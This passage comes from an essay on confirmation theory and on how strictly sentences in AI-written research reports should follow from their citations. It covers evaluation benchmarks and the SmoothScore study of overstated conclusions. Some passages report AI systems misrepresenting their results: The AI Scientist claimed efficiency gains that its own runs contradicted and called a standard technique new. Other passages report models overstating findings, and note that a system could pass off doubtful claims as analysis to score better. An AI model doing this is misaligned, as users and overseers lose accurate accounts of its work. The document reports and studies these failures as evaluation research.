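The same table shows that evidence can support each of two claims without supporting their combination. This time the evidence is that a man won. Three of the five men are local, so the probability that a local won rises from 1/2 to 3/5. Three of the five men are juniors, so the probability that a junior won also rises from 1/2 to 3/5. But only one of the three local juniors is a man, so the probability that a local junior won falls from 3/10 to 1/5.

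| News | Claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman wins | An out-of-towner wins | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| A woman wins | A senior wins | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| A woman wins | An out-of-towner or a senior wins | 7/10 | 3/5 |
| A man wins | A local wins | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| A man wins | A junior wins | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| A man wins | A local junior wins | 3/10 | 1/5 |

Evidence can support a claim while counting against something the claim implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation considers a report that one company's revenue rose in 2019. The report gives some support to the claim that revenue rose throughout the company's industry, since a general expansion would explain it. That claim implies that a particular competitor's revenue also rose. But the company may have grown by taking customers from that competitor, so the report may well count against the implication. A research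 answer that used the report to claim that revenue rose throughout the industry could then validly infer that the competitor's revenue rose, even if the report made that less likely.

In another example, visitors to a zoo see animals that look like zebras. The animals' appearance is evidence that they are zebras, and if they are zebras, they are not mules in disguise. Yet their appearance can't be evidence against the disguise, because cleverly disguised mules would look exactly the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) reports one explanation of why visitors may still dismiss the possibility of a disguise: they know from background knowledge, not from what they see in the pen, that disguising mules would be expensive and pointless.

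### Which of Hempel's conditions survive

The news that a woman has won is a counterexample to the special consequence condition, and the news that a man has won is a counterexample to the conjunction condition, under which evidence that supports each of two claims also supports their conjunction. Hempel did not list the conjunction condition separately, but it follows from a more general one he did list, under which evidence that confirms several sentences also confirms whatever follows from them together.

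Hempel also required that consistent evidence never confirm two hypotheses that contradict each other. Incremental support violates this consistency condition too. Learning that a woman has won raises the probability of "a local junior wins" from 3/10 to 2/5 and that of "an out-of-town senior wins" from 3/10 to 3/5, although only one of these can be true. Evidence can reasonably support rival hypotheses in this way. For example, when antibiotics fail to cure an infection, the failure makes a bacterial cause less likely and so supports several competing viral diagnoses at once.

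Most of the conditions hold up better if support means high probability. A consequence of a claim is true whenever the claim is, so it is at least as probable and passes any probability threshold the claim passes. Two contradictory claims can't both have a probability above 1/2. The conjunction condition fails in both senses of support.

| Condition | Evidence raises the probability | Evidence makes the probability high |
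|---|---|---|
| Evidence supports whatever it entails | Holds, unless the claim was already certain | Holds |
| Support carries over to consequences | Fails | Holds |
| Support for two claims carries over to both together | Fails | Fails |
| Evidence never supports two contradictory claims | Fails | Holds |

Earman and Salmon doubt that Hempel meant high probability by "confirm", because he wanted the sight of one black raven to confirm that all ravens are black, and a single bird can hardly make that probable. Hempel's conditions and his examples therefore fit different senses of "confirm".

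People often switch between the senses of "support" without noticing. A writer who finds that a page supports a bold claim may retreat to a weaker one to be safe. The weaker claim is at least as probable, but the page may not be evidence for it. For the same reason, a checker who finds that a source makes each part of a sentence more likely has not shown that it makes the whole sentence more likely.

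### When every claim is probable but the whole is not

Even when each claim in a report is very likely to be true, the report as a whole may be unlikely to be free of errors, because the small risks add up. Suppose a report contains 20 statistically independent claims, each with a 95% probability of being true. The probability that all 20 are true is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. With 50 such claims, it is about 8%. For a report of 20 claims to have a 95% chance of being entirely correct, each claim would need a probability of about 99.7%.

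The probability that all 20 claims are true depends on whether they are independent. If they all relied on one source and were true or false together, it would be 95%. In the worst case it would be zero, as with the claims that each ticket in a 20-ticket lottery will lose.

The million-ticket raffle in Section 2 gives rise to the lottery paradox, which philosophers usually credit to Henry Kyburg. Before the draw, it seems reasonable to believe that any given ticket will lose. It also seems reasonable to believe everything that follows from our beliefs taken together. But then we would have to believe that every ticket will lose, while knowing that one will win. Kyburg kept the belief about each ticket and denied that we should believe everything our beliefs jointly imply. Pollock gives up the belief about each ticket, on the grounds that the reasons for these beliefs are equally good but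 the beliefs can't all be true, so the reasons defeat one another, as the two friends' statements about the weather do.

Pollock's main argument concerns betting. Suppose a ticket costs one dollar and the prize is a billion dollars. With a chance of one in a million, the ticket is worth about $1,000 on average, and a rational person should buy it. Someone who believed that the ticket would lose would have no reason to buy it, however large the prize. The right belief is therefore only that the ticket will very probably lose. Carnap had made a similar point in 1950, using a lottery to question the practice of acting as though highly likely statements were certain.

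The preface paradox resembles a research report more closely than the lottery paradox does. An author has checked every statement in a long book and believes each one, but admits in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Both attitudes seem sensible, yet the statements and the admission can't all be true. Learning that all the other lottery tickets had lost would prove that the remaining ticket had won, but learning that all the other statements in the book were correct would give no comparable reason to think that the remaining one was wrong. It might even increase confidence in the author. So the author's reasons for the separate statements don't defeat one another as the reasons about the tickets do.

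A reader can thus trust each of 20 well-supported claims in a report and still expect to find an error among them. That is a problem for a conclusion that needs all 20 to be true. Pollock holds that an argument is as strong as its weakest link, so a conclusion drawn from 20 equally well-supported premises can be as well justified as each of them. But if "95%" means that such claims are true 19 times out of 20, the probability calculus implies that all 20 premises will be true only about one time in three. Readers who want to know how often such a conclusion is right need the lower figure.

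### Total evidence

Carnap also used the chess table to show that two pieces of evidence can each support a claim but together count against it. Before any news, the probability that a man wins is 1/2. News that a local player has won raises it to 3/5, because three of the five locals are men. News that a junior has won does the same, because three of the five juniors are men. But if both pieces of news are correct, the winner is a local junior, and only one of the three local juniors is a man, so the probability falls to 1/3.

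Salmon imagines two scientists who test the same hypothesis in separate laboratories and each get a positive result. The two results together may still not support the hypothesis. A research answer that cites only one piece of evidence can mislead in the same way. For example, an answer that cited only the news about the junior could accurately report that this news made a male winner more likely, even though the evidence as a whole made a male winner less likely.

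Carnap's remedy was the requirement of total evidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, a person should bet on a claim according to its probability given all the relevant evidence available to them at the time. Carnap placed this rule in the methodology of induction, which concerns how to apply inductive logic. In the chess example, "Given that a junior won, the probability that a man won is 3/5" remains true after the second piece of news arrives, but 3/5 is no longer the right probability to act on.

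The requirement also fits Pollock's account. Suppose 60% of the juniors are men and the winner is a junior, so someone concludes that the winner is probably a man. If they then learn that the winner belongs to a narrower group with a different percentage of men, Pollock treats this discovery as an undercutting defeater. The 60% figure is still correct for juniors, but it is no longer a good reason for a conclusion about the winner.

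Suppose a reader gives S3, the general claim that four-day weeks reduce turnover, a probability of 50% before reading A and 60% after. C, the news article, only repeats A, so the probability stays at 60%. B is a controlled study that finds no difference. If that result is four times as likely when S3 is false as when it is true, and does not otherwise depend on A's result, B lowers the probability to about 27%. The passages the answer cites support S3, but the evidence available to the system as a whole counts against it.

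Carnap's requirement covers only the evidence a person has, so it doesn't require a reader to consult everything ever written. Meeting it still takes more than comparing a claim with its citation. An answer that states S3 without qualification encourages the reader to rely on it, and whether that reliance is reasonable also depends on the documents the system found but did not cite.

The requirement creates what philosophers call the problem of old evidence. Once a reader is certain of a finding, its probability is 1, and taking it into account again doesn't change the probability of any claim. On the incremental definition, a known fact would then support no claim. Yet an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, known long before Einstein proposed general relativity in 1915, was among the best early evidence for the theory. One reply is to judge a finding's support by what a person would have believed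 without it. This is also a natural way to judge a citation: compare the probability of the claim given everything else with its probability once the source is added. To decide whether to believe the claim, the reader considers all the evidence, including the source.

### Where the starting probabilities come from

The calculation for S2 began at 50%, a figure that did not come from source A. The main objection to probabilistic accounts of support is that each result depends on a prior probability, the probability of the claim before the new evidence, and it is often unclear what makes one prior better than another.

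Carnap hoped that logic would supply the priors. His *On Inductive Logic* (1945) describes the degree of confirmation as a kind of partial entailment. If *e* entails *h*, then *h* is true in every possible situation in which *e* is true. If *e* confirms *h* to degree 3/4, then *h* is true in three quarters of those situations. But that fraction depends on how much weight each situation has, which one must decide before calculating it.

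Carnap rejected the principle of indifference, which treats alternatives as equally likely whenever nothing favours one over another, because it leads to contradictions. Under this principle, the claim that a four-day week reduces turnover has a probability of 1/2 if the only alternative is that it does not, but 1/3 if the alternatives are that it increases turnover or leaves it unchanged.

Other choices of weights avoid the contradiction but give very different results. Suppose there are three firms, and turnover either fell or did not fall in each. The function that Carnap favoured gives equal weight to each possible number of firms with a fall: none, one, two or three. If turnover fell in the first two firms, the probability that it fell in the third rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Earman and Salmon describe an alternative that gives a weight of 1/20 each to "none" and "all three", and 9/20 each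 to "one" and "two". With these weights, the same two observations lower the probability for the third firm from 1/2 to 1/4. Both functions obey the rules of probability. Most people would reject the second, because it treats falls in some firms as evidence against a fall in the next, but Earman and Salmon ask what guarantees in advance that the world is regular enough to justify preferring the first.

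Many philosophers have responded by giving up the search for a single correct prior. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction*, today's most popular theory of confirmation comes largely from replacing Carnap's logical probabilities with personal degrees of belief. The most permissive versions allow any prior that obeys the rules of probability. Stricter versions add constraints, but philosophers have not agreed on which ones.

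Those who allow personal priors often add that enough evidence makes the differences between those priors unimportant. Suppose one reader gives S2 a probability of 10% and another gives it 90%. A controlled trial with a likelihood ratio of 14 would bring them to 61% and 99%, and a second, independent trial of the same strength to 96% and 99.9%. Mathematicians have proved that such convergence happens under very general conditions. But it can take more evidence than anyone has, and it never happens to someone who starts at exactly zero. Carnap's own system could give universal laws a prior of zero in a world with infinitely many objects.

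The likelihood ratio partly avoids the problem, because people with different priors can sometimes agree on how well each hypothesis predicts the evidence. Agreement is easiest for controlled experiments, where the researchers have excluded most other explanations. It is harder for A, because the chance that turnover would have fallen even if the shorter week had no effect depends on what else might have caused the fall and how likely each of those causes was.

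If the two readers accept the earlier estimate of 1.75 for A, the first reader's probability for S2 rises from 10% to 16% and the second's from 90% to 94%. They agree that A supports S2 in the incremental sense, and would agree from any priors other than 0% or 100%. They still disagree about whether S2 is probably true, and A alone is not enough to resolve that disagreement.

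## Whether every sentence should follow from its citation

A source can support a claim without entailing it, as source A does with S2, the claim that the shorter week reduced turnover at the 20 British firms. A system writing a report could leave such a claim out, soften it to fit what the source shows, or report the source's figures and present the claim as its own inference, with reasons. Researchers who evaluate cited answers disagree about which of these to reward.

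### The case for a strict standard

Under a strict standard, the sources cited for a sentence must entail it. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. Readers cannot assess an inference that the answer does not show them.
2. Language models' own inferences are not yet reliable enough to take on trust.
3. People can check entailment with fair agreement.
4. So every sentence should follow from the sources it cites.

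Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the problem of hidden inferences with The AI Scientist, a system that plans experiments, runs them and writes them up. One of its tasks was to reduce the resources needed to train neural networks without losing accuracy. The system's method raised accuracy but used 23% more computation and took 18% longer, and its paper still claimed improved efficiency. The logs recorded which code had run, but not why the system had treated higher accuracy as improved efficiency. Independent evaluators needed hours to work out what had happened.

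But a writer can fix a hidden inference by showing it, so the example is no reason to leave conclusions out. Defenders of the strict standard can reply that few readers will work through the reasoning even when it is on the page, and that a fluent bad argument may persuade them more than a bare claim would. That worry is fair, but it is also a reason to distrust any long report, including one that contains only sentences that follow from their citations.

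In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models to write answers and label each sentence's use of its sources as a quotation, a compression (a shortened restatement) or an inference. The models did well on quotations and much worse on inferences. But a model got credit only if it named the same source sentences and the same label as a reference answer, so it could lose credit for a sound inference drawn from other sentences. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also old by now.

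Newer systems still make the mistake that worries defenders of the strict standard. In tests by Singha Roy and colleagues, one report included the claim that three techniques for speeding up language models would together keep very large models fast. The cited documents showed that each technique can make models more efficient in some settings, so a reader who checked the techniques one at a time would have found support for each. But none of the documents tested the three together, and each technique adds some overhead of its own.

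Pairs of Rashkin and colleagues' trained annotators agreed on support about nine times in ten, but agreement can be lower on answers to ordinary web questions. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) studied 45 systems that took part in TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search technology. Human assessors and the judge model GPT-4o each decided whether a passage gave a sentence full, partial or no support. Their verdicts matched for 56% of pairs when the assessors had not seen GPT-4o's verdict and 72% when they had, though some assessors may have deferred to it. An independent person who re-examined a sample sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original assessors, which indicates that the assessors also made mistakes.

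Looser standards do not obviously make annotators agree more. Singha Roy and colleagues had two annotators use a five-point scale to rate how far claims overstated the evidence. The two gave the same score only 58% of the time, although they were within one point of each other 96% of the time. People can check entailment fairly consistently when both the claim and the passage are precise, but vague wording makes judgments less consistent under any standard.

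The argument gives good reason to require that any sentence presented as reporting a source follow from that source, but it does not show that an answer should contain only such sentences.

### The case for a graded standard

The rival argument is based on the kinds of questions people ask. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 TREC test gave systems 105 questions, each several sentences long. One question, which a single page is unlikely to answer, asked how sport affects society through pay, inclusion, culture and business, and how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes.

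Several pages together may still entail a sentence that none of them states alone, as the three running times did for the film trilogy. *CompareDR* (2026), a set of tests for research reports, allows this in its instructions for the judge model: "Joint evidence may support a claim, but do not infer missing premises." The rule allows sums, dates and lists. It excludes S2 because the missing premise, that nothing else caused the fall in turnover, is the point in doubt.

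Supporters of a graded standard say that if checkers enforce a rule that every sentence must follow from its citation, the system can only list findings, and the user, who has read none of the sources, has to draw the conclusion. They also say that checkers who don't enforce the rule let strong conclusions through because part of the sentence matches the source.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, tested whether language models can distinguish a claim that a passage warrants from one that overstates it. They paired 198 warranted claims with slightly stronger versions. For example, one passage said that men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague, and the stronger claim dropped "may". Four judge models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored how well the passage supported each version. In 47.2% of cases, the judges failed to score the warranted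 version higher.

A defender of strictness can answer that the problem is careless checking, not the rule, since a strict judge should reject all of the stronger claims. The experiment partly supports this. The failure rate fell to 24.5% when the judge was instructed to check whether the passage warranted the full strength of the claim. But the scoring scheme can also hide an overstated claim. Take the sentence "The shorter week cut turnover from 12% to 9%." Source A supports the figures but not the causal claim. Under the TREC rules, the sentence could still receive "partial support" and half a point, even though the causal claim matters most to the reader.

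A graded standard asks instead whether a claim's strength and scope fit the evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues turn this into a scale by asking for the smallest repair that would make the claim faithful to the cited documents:

| Score | Repair needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Change the strength, scope, comparison or causal wording |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present it as mixed |
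| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

The wording of the claim determines what counts against it. Isolated failures do not refute "this method can work", but a single sound counterexample refutes "this method always works". Refuting "this method generally works" requires evidence about how often it fails. On this scale S2 would probably score 3, because "reduced" has to become "may have reduced". S3, the claim about four-day weeks in general, would score 4 or 5.

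Scores for "fit" can vary with the judge. Singha Roy and colleagues gave the same rubric to several judge models and compared their scores with a human annotator's on 73 claims. GPT-5 matched the annotator's score exactly 56% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored more harshly, did so only 19% of the time. Yet all the judges ranked the three systems in the sample in the same order as the annotator. The scale therefore seems more useful for comparing systems than for deciding whether to keep a particular sentence.

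Like an entailment check, this graded test misses evidence that the report does not cite, such as B for S3. Its score also takes longer to confirm, because a reader has to read all the cited documents, whereas an entailment check often requires only one passage.

### Stating the inference

An intermediate proposal is to report what the sources state, mark any further conclusion as the author's own, and give the reasoning that connects them. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin set out the parts of such reasoning in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Hitchcock's *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) recounts his standard example, which concerns the nationality of a man called Harry. The table applies Toulmin's scheme to S2.

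| Part | Toulmin's example | S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | The shorter week reduced turnover |
| Data: what the author has to go on | Harry was born in Bermuda | Turnover fell from 12% to 9% during the trial |
| Warrant: the rule that permits the step | People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects | When turnover falls soon after firms shorten the week, the change is often part of the reason |
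| Backing: the grounds for the rule | The British Nationality Acts | None given |
| Qualifier: the strength of the conclusion | Presumably | Possibly |
| Rebuttal: conditions that would defeat it | Neither parent is British, or he has changed nationality | A weaker job market kept people in their jobs |

Toulmin's "rebuttal" is broader than Pollock's "rebutting defeater", so the weaker job market belongs in the "rebuttal" row even though it would only undercut the inference to S2.

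Hitchcock stresses that a warrant is a general rule, not another premise. Because it is general, a reader who knows nothing about the 20 firms can still ask whether the rule for S2 would hold for firms that shortened the week just as a recession began. The empty backing row also shows that the argument gives no support for the rule.

The argumentation theorists van Eemeren, Grootendorst and Kruiger objected that in practice nobody can tell data and warrants apart. Hitchcock tried to separate them in 50 arguments sampled from books in a university library and had difficulty with only one. Since he did the sorting himself, this shows that the distinction is workable, but not that two people would classify the same statements the same way.

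Several warrants can also fit the same step, and the one a model writes down may have played no part in producing its conclusion. Hitchcock answers the first difficulty by evaluating an argument on whether some well-established rule permits the step, regardless of which rule the author had in mind. This helps with the second difficulty too, because readers can judge the stated reasoning on its merits, whatever led the model to its conclusion.

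Some research systems already record part of this structure. *ScholarStack* (2026) stores each conclusion drawn across papers with the studies considered, and marks each cited item as supporting, opposing or limiting. Rasheed and colleagues propose a graph that labels every reasoning step as "deduction", "induction" or "synthesis". But their citation quality score measures whether the cited source entails the claim, so a properly labelled induction could still fail.

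The main danger of exempting analysis from citation checks is that a system could do better on a test by presenting its doubtful claims as analysis. *CiteEval* does not score citations for statements that reason from earlier sentences of the answer. Such statements, together with remarks about planning and admissions that the documents hold no answer, made up 9.3% of those its annotators examined. *DEER* (2025) does not require citations for an author's own findings or subjective claims. *ReportBench* (2025) leaves out "opinions, analysis, or subjective interpretations" when it collects uncited statements to check.

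A checker should assess an answer's reported data and its conclusion separately. Sentences that report data should follow from their citations. The conclusion can go beyond the citations, but its strength should match the data and the warrant (the reasoning that connects them). Marking an inference then gives the checker more to examine.

### S2 and S3 under each standard

| Standard | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|
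| Original | "The four-day week reduced turnover at those firms." (A) | "Four-day weeks reduce turnover." (A, C) |
| Strict | "Turnover at those firms fell from 12% to 9% during the trial." (A) | "Turnover fell during a trial of four-day weeks at 20 UK software firms." (A) |
| Graded | "The four-day week may have reduced turnover at those firms, but the trial had no control group." (A) | "The evidence that four-day weeks reduce turnover is weak and mixed." (A, B) |
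| Marked inference | "Turnover fell from 12% to 9% during the trial (A). Our inference is that the shorter week may have helped, since changes in hours often affect whether people stay. A weaker job market could also explain the fall." | "Turnover fell in an uncontrolled trial at 20 UK software firms (A), but a controlled study of 40 Spanish factories found no difference (B). We infer that a general effect is unproven, because controlled comparisons are usually better evidence. Software firms may still differ from factories." |

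The strict version of S3 repeats S1 and doesn't answer the user's question. It also passes without mentioning B. The graded version answers the question in one line, but the reader has to take "weak and mixed" on trust. The marked version gives the reasons but is several times as long, so a writer would probably reserve it for the conclusions users are most likely to act on.

### Four hard cases

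Wang and colleagues describe an answer which states that a drug causes a side effect, citing a study that found only an association and included a warning that it could not establish the cause. A strict checker would accept only "is associated with". A graded checker might also accept "may cause", which is vague because "may" fits a probability of 5% as well as one of 60%. If the causal claim were marked as an inference, the answer would have to include reasons why other explanations are unlikely, for example that patients who took the drug were no sicker to begin with. Even the strict standard would pass an answer that used "causes" if the researchers had overstated their result and written the same word.

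Comparisons between separate studies cause a different problem. Suppose an invented source D reports that turnover at 30 hotels fell from 40% to 36% after they introduced flexible hours. The fall in D is larger in percentage points (four against three), while the fall in A is larger as a proportion (a quarter against a tenth). Both statements follow from the sources, so a strict checker would pass either one, but readers would take it as a verdict on the two policies. A graded checker should object that the industries differ and that neither source had a control group. To mark the inference, the writer would need a warrant such as "uncontrolled trials in different industries show which policy works better". Few people would accept that rule once it was written down, so the writer should drop the comparison. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed that systems asked which of two approaches is more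 promising tend to choose one and drop important qualifications to justify the choice.

Recommendations never follow from findings alone, because they also depend on what someone wants. Under the strict standard, an answer can report a source's recommendation but cannot make its own. Hitchcock discusses the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. One possible warrant is that anything no more dangerous than a legal thing should also be legal. Stating this warrant reveals a value judgement that no study of the two drugs could settle.

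The graded standard allows recommendations as long as they are no narrower or firmer than the evidence. One system in Singha Roy and colleagues' tests wrote that AI models that keep learning should protect old knowledge in a "soft and probabilistic" way rather than freeze it permanently. This recommendation scored 4 because the documents showed that freezing also works. A version written from the full documents, with instructions to match claims to evidence, scored 1. It kept the advice to protect old knowledge but listed both methods.

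The last case is a claim such as "No trial has tested the four-day week in hospitals." Usually no passage contains this statement, and the claim rests on a search that found nothing. *CompareDR* rightly tells its judge that failing to obtain a source is not the same as finding a contradiction.

A search that finds no trial is stronger evidence that none exists if the search was likely to find one. Suppose there is a 50% chance beforehand that a trial exists. An empty result raises the probability that there is no trial to 91% if the search would find an existing trial 90% of the time, but only to 59% if it would find one 30% of the time. A reader who sees only "no trial has tested this" can't tell which kind of search was done.

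Rasheed and colleagues report that the AI Scientist presented micro-batching, a standard training technique, as new because its simple keyword searches missed earlier work that used other terms. Calling a technique new means claiming that nobody has used it before, and one earlier paper is enough to refute that claim.

A strict checker could accept "Searches of two medical databases on 1 December found no trial in hospitals" if the sentence cited the search record. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes methods that provide such a record by defining the search criteria and noting which studies the reviewers included or excluded. Going from "we found none" to "there are none" is still an inference. It assumes that a search of this kind would probably have found a trial, and it could fail if trials were unpublished, in other languages or under other names. *ScholarStack* avoids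 this inference by stating that a conclusion covers only the evidence considered, not the whole field. The graded standard works worst for claims that something does not exist, because a judge who sees only the cited documents cannot tell what the search missed.

### What published evaluations require

Even evaluations meant to be strict differ in what they count as full support. For medical answers, *MedCite* (2025) calls a statement fully supported only if the citations explicitly support all its key terms. If an article discusses a class of treatments and the statement names one member of that class, the rating may be only "partially supported". This rules out some valid deductions, but it also guards against assuming that every drug in a class works equally well.

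*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) compares a claim with each of its sources separately and gives a score of 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for no support. A claim that a film trilogy runs for 558 minutes, citing one page for each film, would score at most 0 against each page, although the three pages together establish the total.

| Evaluation | What it asks | What it gives up |
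|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues | Is the whole sentence true "according to" the source? | Conclusions that go beyond the source |
| *MedCite* | Do the citations explicitly support every key term? | Some valid inferences from a class to its members |
| *CompareDR* | Do the sources jointly support the claim with no missing premise? | Most causal and general conclusions |
| Thakur and colleagues | Does the first cited passage give full, partial or no support? | Support from any later citation |
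| *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* | Does each source support the claim by itself? | Support from sources in combination |
| Wang and colleagues | Does the passage warrant the claim's full strength? | Conclusions from several sources |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | How much repair does the claim need to fit the cited documents? | Quick checks, and evidence the report did not cite |
| Wei and colleagues | Does the model identify its source sentences and how it used them? | Any test of whether an inference is sound |
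| *CiteEval*, *DEER*, *ReportBench* | Do the statements that need citations have good ones? | Checks on some of the answer's own reasoning |

Evaluations can therefore score the same sentence differently. "This suggests that the four-day week reduced turnover", with a citation to A, would fail Rashkin and colleagues' test if the annotators applied it strictly, but might earn half a point for partial support under the TREC rules. Without the citation, it would score zero under the TREC rules, while *ReportBench* could classify it as analysis and not score it.

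## Claims stronger or broader than the evidence

S3, "Four-day weeks reduce turnover", is wrong in a way that is easy to miss. Its sources exist, and turnover did fall at the 20 firms in source A. The answer has turned that one result into a rule about all workplaces. Singha Roy and colleagues call this kind of error smoothing, because the system takes uneven evidence and writes a conclusion without the unevenness. They call a claim smoothed if it meets three conditions:

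1. It is a conclusion that the system drew from evidence it had brought together.
2. Some of that evidence supports at least part of the conclusion.
3. The conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the body of evidence warrants.

The second condition separates smoothing from fabrication, where the system makes up a finding or a source. A reader can often catch a fabrication by opening the cited page and finding no support for the claim. A smoothed claim tends to pass that check because the page gives it some support. To catch it, the reader would have to notice what the claim leaves out, such as the conditions under which a result held. S3 barely meets the first condition, since source C repeats A and the system had only one result to work from.

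### Three patterns

In *unsupported composition*, a system joins separately supported pieces into a conclusion that nobody has tested. One example is the claim in the last section about three techniques for speeding up language models. In another example, a user asked how hospitals could train a shared AI model without pooling patient records. Luna called a combination of several safeguards "the most credible approach", although its documents supported the safeguards only separately. This fails because evidence can support each of two claims without supporting both together, as in the chess tournament.

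*Scope expansion* removes the limits of a result. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, produces skills that carry over to new tasks, while training on worked examples mostly produces memorisation. Some of the cited studies found this, but others found that skills learned from examples can carry over too, and that training on examples sometimes does better. S3 is also scope expansion, because it drops the country, the industry and the six-month period. It also repeats S2's causal claim, which overstates the strength of the evidence rather than its scope.

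*Premature closure* is presenting an open problem as solved. One report claimed that a training method for hospitals "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences in their data while "strictly preserving" privacy. The cited documents showed that the method only reduces both problems. Its performance still gets worse as the hospitals' data differ more, and attackers may be able to extract private information.

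Adding "may" fixes only some of these claims. "Four-day weeks may reduce turnover," for example, is weaker than S3 but just as broad. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes calibration as adjusting several features of a claim together, including its strength, its scope and whether it is presented as possible or demonstrated.

### How SmoothScore works

Singha Roy and colleagues measure smoothing with a procedure called SmoothScore. GPT-5 does the final scoring, and a small model, GPT-5-mini, does every other step.

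SmoothScore first extracts a report's main conclusions, usually four to eight. Many fact-checking methods break a text into the smallest claims they can find, but SmoothScore keeps each conclusion whole, with its hedges and exceptions. If "this works, except in small firms" were split, "this works" would look like an overstatement that the report never made. The model may not extract headings as claims, so an exaggerated heading can go undetected. *The Calibration Turn* argues that calibration should also cover what titles and framing imply.

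Next, the model searches the full text of every document cited anywhere in the report, twice for each conclusion. It first looks for supporting evidence. It then searches as a sceptical reader would and sorts what it finds into three kinds: evidence against the conclusion, evidence of a limitation the conclusion already admits, and successes of rival approaches that the conclusion does not deny. Only the first kind is meant to count against the conclusion.

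The third and fourth steps group the evidence by "aspect", meaning the part of the question it bears on. For S2, one aspect might be how much turnover fell, and another the state of the job market. Grouping puts findings on the same point side by side, even if they come from different documents or conflict.

Finally, GPT-5 scores the claim against the grouped evidence on the repair scale in the last section, from 1 (no repair) to 5 (replace the conclusion). Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as material smoothing, because the original claim would lead a reader to a materially different conclusion than the repaired version would.

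GPT-5 has instructions not to count the items for and against a claim. One report predicted that reinforcement learning would become "a mainstream component" of training for reasoning models. The searches found 61 items supporting this claim, including a model whose score on a mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. They also found 77 items against it, including a strong model trained on 1,000 examples without reinforcement learning. The claim still scored 2 because a method can be mainstream without being the only one that works.

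### Results for seven systems

Singha Roy and colleagues used 125 questions from four benchmarks (sets of test tasks): ResearcherBench, ScholarQA-CS2, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics. From the last two, they kept only open-ended questions that require synthesizing many sources, so the results don't measure how often systems overstate simple facts. SmoothScore extracted about 5,700 conclusions from the reports. Each cell below gives the lowest and highest result across the four benchmarks.

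| System | Mean score | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 1.66–1.95 | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 1.82–1.93 | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.20–2.42 | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.30–2.55 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu (open model) | 2.49–2.70 | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST (open model) | 2.50–2.88 | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.05–3.27 | 85–93% | 22–35% |

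Even the two OpenAI systems overstated about a quarter of their main conclusions. Scores of 5, which include outright fabrications, were given to at most 3% of claims for every system except QUEST, which reached 7% on one benchmark. Gemini had the highest mean scores, but its claims almost never scored 5. A check for fabricated claims would therefore have missed most of the problems in its reports.

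### Whether people agree on the score

One objection to SmoothScore is that people can reasonably disagree about how strong a claim the evidence warrants. On the 73 claims that people also scored, GPT-5 gave the same score as an annotator about as often as a second annotator did (56% vs. 58%), and its score was within one point of the annotator's on 93% of the claims.

The 93% is less impressive than it sounds, because almost all the scores are between 1 and 4. A judge that gave every claim a 2 would be within one point on every claim that the annotator scored 1, 2 or 3. One point can also decide whether a claim counts as materially smoothed. The annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that GPT-5 scored that high.

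The averages also depend on the judge. On these 73 claims, Luna's mean score was 1.96 from the annotator, 1.71 from GPT-5 and 2.88 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's means were 2.71, 3.04 and 4.42, in the same order. All three judges rated Gemini as overstating more, but the gap between the two systems was 0.75 points with the annotator and 1.33 with GPT-5. The sample covered only three systems and neither Claude model, so the human scores don't test the finding that Anthropic's systems smooth more than OpenAI's. That finding also relies on a judge made by OpenAI.

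Specialists who grade evidence also disagree. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, a review of medical reviews, pairs of reviewers used GRADE, a standard scheme for rating the certainty of medical evidence. Their agreement averaged 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and one pair reached only 0.5. The two SmoothScore annotators reached 0.62 on the same scale when judging whether a claim deserved a 3 or more. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which scored overstatement in machine-learning papers written by people, also reports 0.62 for agreement between its models and human evaluators, though on a different statistic.

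Some of the disagreement comes from how the claims are worded. Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, studied summaries of short stories. One summary said aliens had abducted a character, but the story mentioned only strange figures. Some readers accepted the summary as a fair reading and others rejected it, both with good reason. When a language model rewrote such claims to stay closer to the story, the share on which all three annotators agreed rose by 21 percentage points. Words such as "promising" and "credible", common in the conclusions of research reports, probably divide readers in the same way.

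With this much disagreement, SmoothScore's percentages are less certain than the order in which it ranks the systems.

### Summaries of single papers

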